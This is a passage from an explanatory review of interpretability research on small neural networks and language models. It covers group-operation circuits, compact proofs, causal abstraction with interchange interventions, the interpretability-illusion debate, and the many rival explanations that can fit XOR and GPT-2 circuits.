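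Their interventions are less convincing than they look. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the loss several million times smaller, which Stander and colleagues considered a strange result that the matrix account doesn't predict. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. A prime modulus offers no exact cosets to use, yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction. (One could appeal to the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues, but that is a looser account than the one the interventions were meant to test.)

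Wu and colleagues also explain the absolute-value result. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, so the network assigns higher probability to answers it already gets right.

### How the neurons fit together

According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier accounts describe single neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons combine. In the coset account, a neuron's two numbers only have to cancel in the right cases. Many choices of numbers would do that, including some that also nearly cancel in many wrong cases. The matrix account doesn't explain what the ReLUs do.

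The missing structure involves sets of points that a representation's matrices only rearrange, which Wu and colleagues call ρ-sets. The three corners of the triangle are one such set. For five objects, the standard representation rearranges five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of points from the set, and the values it uses are the points' positions along some direction. In the networks that fit the account, all the neurons in a circuit use the same direction and every pair of points has at least one neuron, so a circuit with five points needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons.

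Because the neurons share their values, their signals add up in a simple way. To see how the circuit scores a candidate answer, we can follow each object. The first shuffle sends it to some place *j*. If we start from its final place in the candidate and work back through the second shuffle, we arrive at some place *k*. The circuit subtracts value(*k*) − value(*j*) from the candidate's score whenever this difference is positive. (It also adds a constant, which is the same for all candidates.)

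For the correct answer, *j* and *k* are the same for every object, so the circuit subtracts nothing. For a wrong answer, *j* and *k* differ for some objects, but the differences add up to zero over all the objects, so at least one is positive. In the earlier example, where the correct answer is BCA, the candidate CAB has differences of −1, −1 and 2 for A, B and C, so it loses 2 points. If each neuron used its own values, the differences would not have to add up to zero, and a wrong answer could receive no penalty.

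In matrix terms, this circuit compares ρ(c) with ρ(a)*M*ρ(b), where *M* is a fixed matrix that depends on the shared values. Chughtai and colleagues' formula compares ρ(c) with ρ(a)ρ(b), so the circuit matches the formula only if *M* is a positive multiple of the identity matrix.

The new account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper. Over 50 training runs, Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

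### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account with an idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is to write a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A program that runs the network on every input meets this requirement, but it is slow and doesn't use the explanation. A program that always returns zero meets it too. A good explanation should let the program guarantee a high accuracy with less computation than running every input. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to assume the worst case.

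Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The explanation was that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. Checking all 17 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Their best proof that used the whole explanation needed about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70%.

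For the shuffles, Wu and colleagues' program works in four steps:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the ρ-set account exactly.
2. It runs the ideal network on one pair of shuffles to find the margin by which the correct answer wins. One run is enough, because the penalties depend only on the mismatches between *j* and *k*, so the margin is the same for every pair.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones.
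4. It counts the pairs for which this limit is smaller than the margin. On those pairs the real network must be right.

For a network with *m* neurons and a group of *n* elements, the number of operations is proportional to *mn*³ for checking every input and to *mn*² for the proof.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine shuffles of five objects. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed a mean accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. A similar program based on the coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network.

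The average guarantee of 50.4% comes almost entirely from 55 of the networks, in which Wu and colleagues found no departure from their account. The mean guarantee for these was 91.7%, and 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%, so the other 45 must have contributed almost nothing. In some of the 45, the neurons of a circuit didn't share the same direction. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, as if training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, but don't claim to understand them.

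In all 100 networks, each neuron uses a single representation and is nearly constant on cosets, so every network fits both earlier descriptions. Someone who checked only those properties would have concluded that they understood all the networks, including the 45 for which nobody could explain how the neurons produce the answer.

### How much a tight bound proves

Checking every input takes about two seconds and is enough to show that these networks are accurate. The proof is evidence about the mechanism because it requires less computation than that check. It can skip most of the computation only if the real weights are close to those of the ideal network, and any unexplained remainder weakens the proof. This is a stricter test than Stander and colleagues' interventions, which gave similar results in a network without cosets.

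But the proof only has to establish which answer scores highest. It still works if the ideal network differs somewhat from the real one, as long as the errors are smaller than the margin. The proof also doesn't determine what the intermediate states are. We can describe the same ideal weights as matrices acting on points or as values attached to places, without changing the guarantee or the running time. A different explanation might also give an equally good bound.

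A poor bound is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues got a guarantee of zero for the coset account, but they accept that the account is partly right and that their program for it may have relied on needlessly harsh assumptions. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they replaced several of a transformer's weight matrices with simpler approximations. Each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, but they seem better suited to confirming a good explanation than to rejecting a bad one.

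Later work has extended the method to networks with more layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a compact proof to bound the error of a crosscoder, a separate model that describes a network's activations at several layers with one set of features. The proof builds the bound layer by layer, and the bound covers the error in the final activations, not the network's accuracy.

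### Why training produces these neurons

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial theory of why the neurons look as they do. It studies two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It proves that, in a close approximation to early training, each neuron almost certainly ends up using a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if that is different). It also proves that the neuron's weights take the simplest possible matrix form and line up between the input and output layers. Wu and colleagues had observed the same form and a similar alignment in their trained networks.

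The theorem describes neurons one at a time, so it doesn't show that they share a direction or cover every pair of points. For groups in which order doesn't matter, He and colleagues also proved that a wide enough network gets every answer right, but they relied on experiments for shuffles and other groups in which order matters.

It is still hard to predict which representations a network will learn. In He and colleagues' wide networks, larger representations were more common because they start with a larger share of the random initial weights, but in the ReLU networks, the number of neurons a circuit needs seems to matter more. Marchetti and colleagues proved that certain two-layer networks learn the representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group elements. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers generally still discover which representations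 a network uses only after training it.

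## Testing a proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality by swapping internal states

The three teams that studied shuffles worked from the weights towards an explanation. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for its variables in the network.

The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. AABB and ABCD get "yes", and ABCC gets "no". Psychologists have used the task to test abstract thinking in infants and animals because it requires comparing two relations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), some researchers argued that neural networks could never generalise correctly on such tasks.

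The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two objects are the same and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for the last two. The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ equals B₂. A network could also solve the task without B₂, for example by computing only B₁ and doing the rest in the last step.

### Intervening and translating

Geiger, Harding and Icard explain what it means to implement this algorithm with a small hand-built network. Its inputs x₁ to x₄ can each be 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

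h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so u = h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first two inputs are equal and 1 if they differ. Likewise, v = h₃ + h₄ compares the last two. The second layer computes ReLU(u − v), ReLU(v − u), u and v, and the output is

y = ReLU(|u − v| − 0.99u − 0.99v).

The answer is "yes" when y is 0.

| First pair | Second pair | u | v | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
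|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. That must be a mistake, because two unequal pairs would then give 1.98 and the wrong answer, "no". Their network simplifies a larger one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which subtracts the terms with these weights. With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would work without those terms, but they matter when other numbers stand for the objects. If the first pair differs by 5 and the second by 3, |u − v| alone is 2, which would wrongly give "no".

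To compare the network with the algorithm, we need a translation. The units h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, which is 1 if they are equal. In the same way h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂, and C is 1 if y is 0. The second layer doesn't stand for anything. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that the translation covers. L is the network (the low-level system) and H is the algorithm (the high-level one). The intervention *i* fixes some of the network's values, and L_i is the network with those values fixed. "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating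 the intervention and then running the algorithm.

For example, the input 1,1,0,1 gets the answer "no". Suppose we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on the input 1,0,0,0, which are 1 and 0. Then u and v are both 1, so y is 0. This translates to B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. In the algorithm, the same intervention sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0 for this input, so C is again 1. The network's output depends only on u and v, so the table covers every swap of this kind, and the equation always holds.

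The test fails if we choose the wrong units. Suppose h₁ alone stood for B₁. On the input 0,1,0,0 the answer is "no", and setting B₁ to 1 should change it to "yes". But h₁ is 0 on this input and also 0 when the first two inputs are equal, so swapping in its value from an input where they are equal changes nothing.

The translation doesn't cover states that the network never reaches. For instance, no input makes h₁ and h₂ both positive, so the definition doesn't restrict what the network would do if an intervention made them both positive. This gap matters when a method searches for interventions that produce the desired answer.

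### Learning where the variables are

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two rotated values, and answers "true" if the sum is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), its two hidden units have the values −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they have the values 0.60 and 1.28.

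If the first unit stood for the first input, putting its value from 1,1 into the run on 0,1 should make the answer "true". The sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false", because each unit contains a mixture of both inputs. If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees before swapping, each coordinate holds one input, and the swap gives the expected answer.

In this example we know the rotation. For a trained network, Geiger and colleagues find one with a method called distributed alignment search:

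1. Train a network on the task and freeze its weights. Choose an algorithm, the variables to look for, a layer, and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
2. Pick a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the chosen variable the value it has on the source. The result is the predicted answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the layer's activations, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
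4. Compare the network's output with the predicted answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer together.
5. After repeating this for many pairs of inputs, calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

The search can also swap two variables at once, each from its own source. In symbols, if h_b and h_s are the layer's vectors on the base and the source, step 3 replaces h_b with

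h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where the columns of P are the directions assigned to the variable. The formula copies the difference between the two vectors along those directions and leaves the rest of h_b alone.

Because step 4 trains the rotation to fit the proposed algorithm, it might make a wrong algorithm look right. The main protection is that a rotation can do very little. It can't compute whether two bits differ, for example, so it couldn't have made the tally program for parity look like one that works in pairs.

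### What the equality networks had learned

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector, and the networks made no mistakes on vectors that were not in the training data. The table gives the IIA for networks with 16 units per layer when each variable had eight dimensions. Guessing would score about 0.5. The last two rows show results for groups of individual units instead of a learned rotation.

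| Proposed intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First relation only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both relations, units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both relations, units found by trying many groups | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the first layer, the algorithm with both relations predicted the result of every swap. It scored 0.88 with only one dimension per variable and 0.97 with two. The swaps show that the network doesn't carry the first object's identity forward in a separate part of the layer and leave the comparison for later. Behaviour alone couldn't show this, because all three algorithms solve the task perfectly.

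The individual units did badly for the same reason as in the rotated AND network. When a unit takes part in both relations, swapping it to change one also disturbs the other. These scores don't prove that no group of units would work, because the search tried only blocks of neighbouring units. The units closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, so the search missed at least one better group.

The network has presumably begun to combine the two relations by the second layer. But the low scores there show only that a rotation can't separate them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the first layer's advantage disappears with more flexible, non-linear maps.

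These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the swaps used to train the rotation. As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks. The search couldn't raise the score in small networks, although it had some success when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Overfitting therefore seems unlikely to explain a perfect score with 16 units.

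A perfect score can still mislead readers about what a state contains. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car" because every taxi is a car. The proposed algorithm first works out whether one word implies the other, then reverses the result if the sentence is negative. The algorithm's two variables reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9.

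They then searched for smaller parts within the state that seemed to hold the relation between the words. Swapping one part had almost the same effect as swapping the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The state therefore stored the two words themselves. The original swaps couldn't have revealed this, because moving both words to another run also moves the relation between them. When Geiger and colleagues repeated the test on the equality network, the part they looked for scored 0.51. That network's state for the first relation apparently holds "same" or "different" rather than the objects themselves.

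### Comparing prices in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model based on Meta's LLaMA and trained to follow instructions. Their prompts asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. With limits of $1.30 and $8.55, for example, the correct answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right without any special training.

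Searching separately for every possible number of dimensions would have been too slow, so Wu and colleagues learned the number along with the rotation. They tested four algorithms at seven of the model's 32 layers and at each position from the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives each algorithm's best score across these locations.

| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Approximate baseline |
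|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check the limits did much better than the others. They are compatible, because the first just checks the upper limit in the final step. The first has only one variable to locate, so its slightly higher score isn't a reason to prefer it.

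Some pairs of prompts can rule out the possibility that the swaps just copy the final answer. Suppose the base prompt asks about $9.50 and the source about $3.50, both with limits of $1.30 and $8.55. Both amounts are above the lower limit, so swapping the variable that records this should leave the answer at "no". Copying the final answer would change it to "yes". Other pairs can't separate the two explanations. If the base asks about $3.50 and the source about $1.00, the answer should become "no" either way.

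The study's best evidence comes from reusing the learned rotation in new conditions. Wu and colleagues learned one rotation with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones. A rotation for both limits kept a score of 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The state therefore isn't tied to particular prices or to the word Alpaca is about to produce.

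A copy of LLaMA with random weights couldn't do the task at all, but the search still found a rotation with an IIA of up to 0.69, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer. In each of the new conditions, the score fell to zero.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm with a high score may not be the only correct one, and Méloux and colleagues have since found networks that align with many algorithms. The low scores are also inconclusive, because Alpaca might store the midpoint in a way that a rotation can't isolate.

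### Whether a swap can create the state it finds

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a deeper objection: a swap can have the right effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use. They give the example of a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input. For the input x, the units are x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit).

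The third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

Suppose the network is processing x = 1, and we swap in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the input itself. However, the third unit still holds 1, and the change in output comes from the second unit, which no ordinary input activates. The swap transferred the difference between the inputs to this dormant unit from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output.

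To show that this happens in real models, Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass information to later ones about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for one direction with this information in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to be unimportant, and another in the residual stream after that layer.

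In the table, a shift of 100% means that GPT-2 no longer scores the right name above the wrong one on average, and a negative shift means that the right name's lead grew. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing everything that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights.

| What they swapped | Shift away from the right name | Answers that switched to the other name |
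|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the learned direction in the MLP shifts the preference almost halfway, though swapping the whole MLP doesn't weaken the preference at all. Removing the direction's disconnected part removes most of its effect, as expected if the direction works through a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream loses little of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as genuine. They expect similar false directions in many MLPs, because many of an MLP's dimensions are disconnected from its output. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 units feed into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions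 have no effect on that vector.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include all five developers of distributed alignment search, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine direction can have a disconnected part too. As an example, they remove the disconnected part of the third unit in the toy network, which leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, the swap from 1 to 5 then gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the unit that carries the signal.

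This calculation depends on leaving the new direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a direction of length 1, and if we lengthen this one to match, the output is 5 again. (Rescaling therefore lessens the problem, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the problem worse.) The suspect direction also gives 5 when scaled to length 1, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Both groups accept that the distinction there depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the directions' roles. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

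Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They see this as simply a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a transformer often spreads a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

The objection to the word "illusion" seems fair, but the MLP results are still a good reason not to trust a swap just because it works. They cast less doubt on the equality result, because in that network one layer of 16 units feeds another of the same size, which leaves little room for disconnected directions. The Alpaca experiments swapped coordinates of the full vector passed from one layer to the next, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely.

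In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general explanation. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

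Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding a rotation for making the desired answer more likely, even after the effect exceeds what the network itself produces. For film reviews in a small Qwen model, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, training the rotation to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess at this location. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the variable.

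Their comparison works because the desired answer in their tasks is the source input's answer. In hierarchical equality, copying the whole layer would transfer both relations, so it can't be the standard for swapping only one. IIA also measures only whether the answer is right, not how strongly the network favours it. An oversized effect could therefore go unnoticed in the equality and price experiments unless it changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

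### Predicting answers to new questions

If the located variables are part of how a network works, they should also help predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs when no one intervenes. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child has a general state for "same", the child's method should also work for arrows pointing up and down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the state stood for something narrower than sameness.

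Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of prediction on language models, using only linear maps to locate the variables. In the price task, a new question might give the amount in Turkish lira, which shouldn't affect the comparison. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the located variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variations where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

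This gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps over others. A complicated map might reproduce every swap on familiar inputs and still be useless for a question in lira, because nothing ensures that the network will represent the new input in the place the map assigns to it. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this partly justifies linear maps, since later layers can easily read information stored linearly. But they expect the right restriction to vary between tasks and kinds of system, so success with a rotation in one network doesn't settle which maps to allow in another.

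## A small XOR network with thousands of fitting explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and count how many passed such tests.

If we know only that two whole numbers add up to 10, we can't work out what they are, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6. The numbers are not identifiable from their sum, but they would be if we also knew the larger one. For neural networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes identifiability depend on three choices: which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation we allow, and how we measure its errors. If two explanations give the same answers, measuring the same things more precisely won't help us choose between them.

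### Two recipes for XOR

XOR, the parity of two bits, is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One way to compute it is to evaluate "a or b" and "a and b", then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to evaluate "a but not b" and "b but not a", then output 1 if either is true.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a but not b | b but not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
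| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first recipe has the same intermediate values for 0,1 and 1,0. The second has different values for these inputs, but the same values for 0,0 and 1,1. Suppose the input is 1,0 and we replace one intermediate value with its value from 0,1. This changes nothing in the first recipe, but in the second, replacing "a but not b" changes the answer from 1 to 0. The recipes are incompatible in the sense that they have different intermediate states, which respond differently to swaps.

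### Counting the explanations

The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep. A computer can try every resulting circuit, along with a wide range of interpretations for each circuit and of mappings from an algorithm to the network.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that compute XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations, meaning assignments of logic gates to its units. That makes about 45,500 explanations of a network that computes a function with four possible inputs.

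One unit can fit several gates. A unit that adds its two inputs takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the table. It computes "a or b" if we count values above 0.5 as "true", and "a and b" if we count only values above 1.5. We could also let high values mean "false", which turns "a or b" into "neither a nor b". The gates we assign to later units have to be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations but can leave many. Interpretations that differ only in their labels are hardly different explanations, so the size of the average matters less than whether some interpretations differ in which inputs a unit distinguishes.

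The other two questions start from an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one of two XOR algorithms aligned with the network, and whether it aligned in only one place. Both aligned, with 159 perfect minimal mappings across the two. Two incompatible algorithms can both pass the tests because each mapping assigns its variables to its own parts of the network, so the tests swap different parts.

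The number of explanations grew quickly with the width of the layers. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 for explanations that start from a circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 for those that start from an algorithm.

### Whether better criteria would leave one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also trained a network on images of handwritten digits, a more realistic task than XOR, and found 3,209 circuits. This extends the first of their four results beyond a toy problem, but we can't infer from the number of circuits how many algorithms they run.

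Richer tasks might still reduce the number of fitting explanations, since computing only XOR puts few constraints on a network. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number did fall. Language models do far more than compute a few gates, but they are also far wider than these networks, and greater width increases the number of explanations. We can't tell from the XOR experiments which effect is stronger in a language model.

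One could also object that the criteria are too loose. The test for a circuit looks only at its outputs, and an interpretation only has to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. Full causal abstraction asks for more, because it also covers interventions. Méloux and colleagues accept that the field may need stricter criteria if explanations have to be unique. However, their mappings had already passed a causal test, and even the full relation doesn't guarantee a single answer, since the tally program for parity can pass for the pairing program. (With no limits on the map, as Sutter and colleagues proved, practically any algorithm can be mapped to any network.)

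The last suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits in the XOR study were both accurate and minimal, and the 159 mappings were minimal too. The simplest explanation can also be wrong when a network does the same job twice.

### When several pathways are each enough

Suppose a network copies its input bit X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to distinguish two reasons why rival explanations can fit.

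One reason is too little evidence, or underspecification. Several explanations fit what we have observed but disagree about cases we haven't. Restricting the kinds of explanation we allow can help, for example by limiting a probe to a weighted sum. The other reason is redundancy, or overdetermination, where several pathways in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. In that case, the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more specific interventions.

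The circuit {A} passes the usual test, in which everything outside the circuit is set to zero, because A alone reproduces X. {B} and {A, B} also pass. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole mechanism, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No general preference can break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions can tell these circuits apart. If X is 0 and we set A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains. Adding interventions like these can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But we could choose these interventions because we knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, the pathways may be redundant only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which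 interventions will separate them.

### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) doubt that the circuits in the XOR study are the same kind of thing as circuits in a transformer, whose components pass information through the residual stream. They looked for competing circuits in GPT-2 instead, using the sentences about Mary and John. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each circuit chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero.

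This looks like the example with A and B, but one result doesn't fit. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 left over 90% of the second in place, yet the remaining network produced the right name only 46% of the time, which is close to chance. If the circuits were independent pathways, the second should have kept working. Either the shared connections are important, or the other connections left in the network interfere.

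The shared part does seem important. Over repeated searches, Chen and colleagues arrived at 11 common connections, which alone still gave over 90% accuracy. When they barred the search from using three of these, the circuits it found averaged only 52.3%. They argue that even these three are dispensable, because the search succeeded without them once it handled sentences where the repeated name comes first separately from those where it comes second. But the right answer is always the second name mentioned in the first group and the first name in the second group, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

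In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits can look different yet compute the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should continue A B C D … A B C with D. They used sets of tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and included some connections that the other circuits lacked, but those connections also helped with common tokens, and internal states from runs on rare and common tokens were interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in the circuits for most token sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

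The tests used by Bayat Makou and colleagues can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and checked that the rules relied on different components. The same tests then showed different circuits and different computations. They didn't look for differences between token positions or inside a component, so they could have missed some specialisation in the copying task.

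The number of circuits is therefore a poor measure of the number of algorithms. The search deletes connections one at a time, and when two are interchangeable, a slight change in the input can determine which one remains. The same caution applies to the 85 XOR circuits and the 3,209 circuits for handwritten digits. The stronger evidence in the XOR study is that two different algorithms both aligned with one network.

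### Why nobody can list the explanations of a large network

The two circuits in GPT-2 each contained about 4% of the roughly 32,500 candidate connections. The number of possible circuits has nearly 9,800 digits.

Exhaustive testing is still possible for a small part of a model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "France" in this example. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. A few of the neurons were usually enough to cause this change, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could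 each cause it.

Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this difference is only suggestive. A modest preference is also easier to disrupt. Activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is disruption. These neurons may also not be the ones that normally produce the answer, as Makelov and colleagues warned about swaps.

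In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved results suggesting that a cleverer search than going through every subset is unlikely to work in general. They studied the problem of finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output of a network made only of MLP layers. This problem is NP-hard even for a single input. Researchers know no method for NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as the problems grow, and most doubt that one exists. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still.

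Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow, and so is finding one that is only close to the smallest. Counting the circuits is also intractable, so we can't generally find out how many competing explanations there are. These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. For a single input, researchers could translate the search into a standard logic problem that has good software for solving it.

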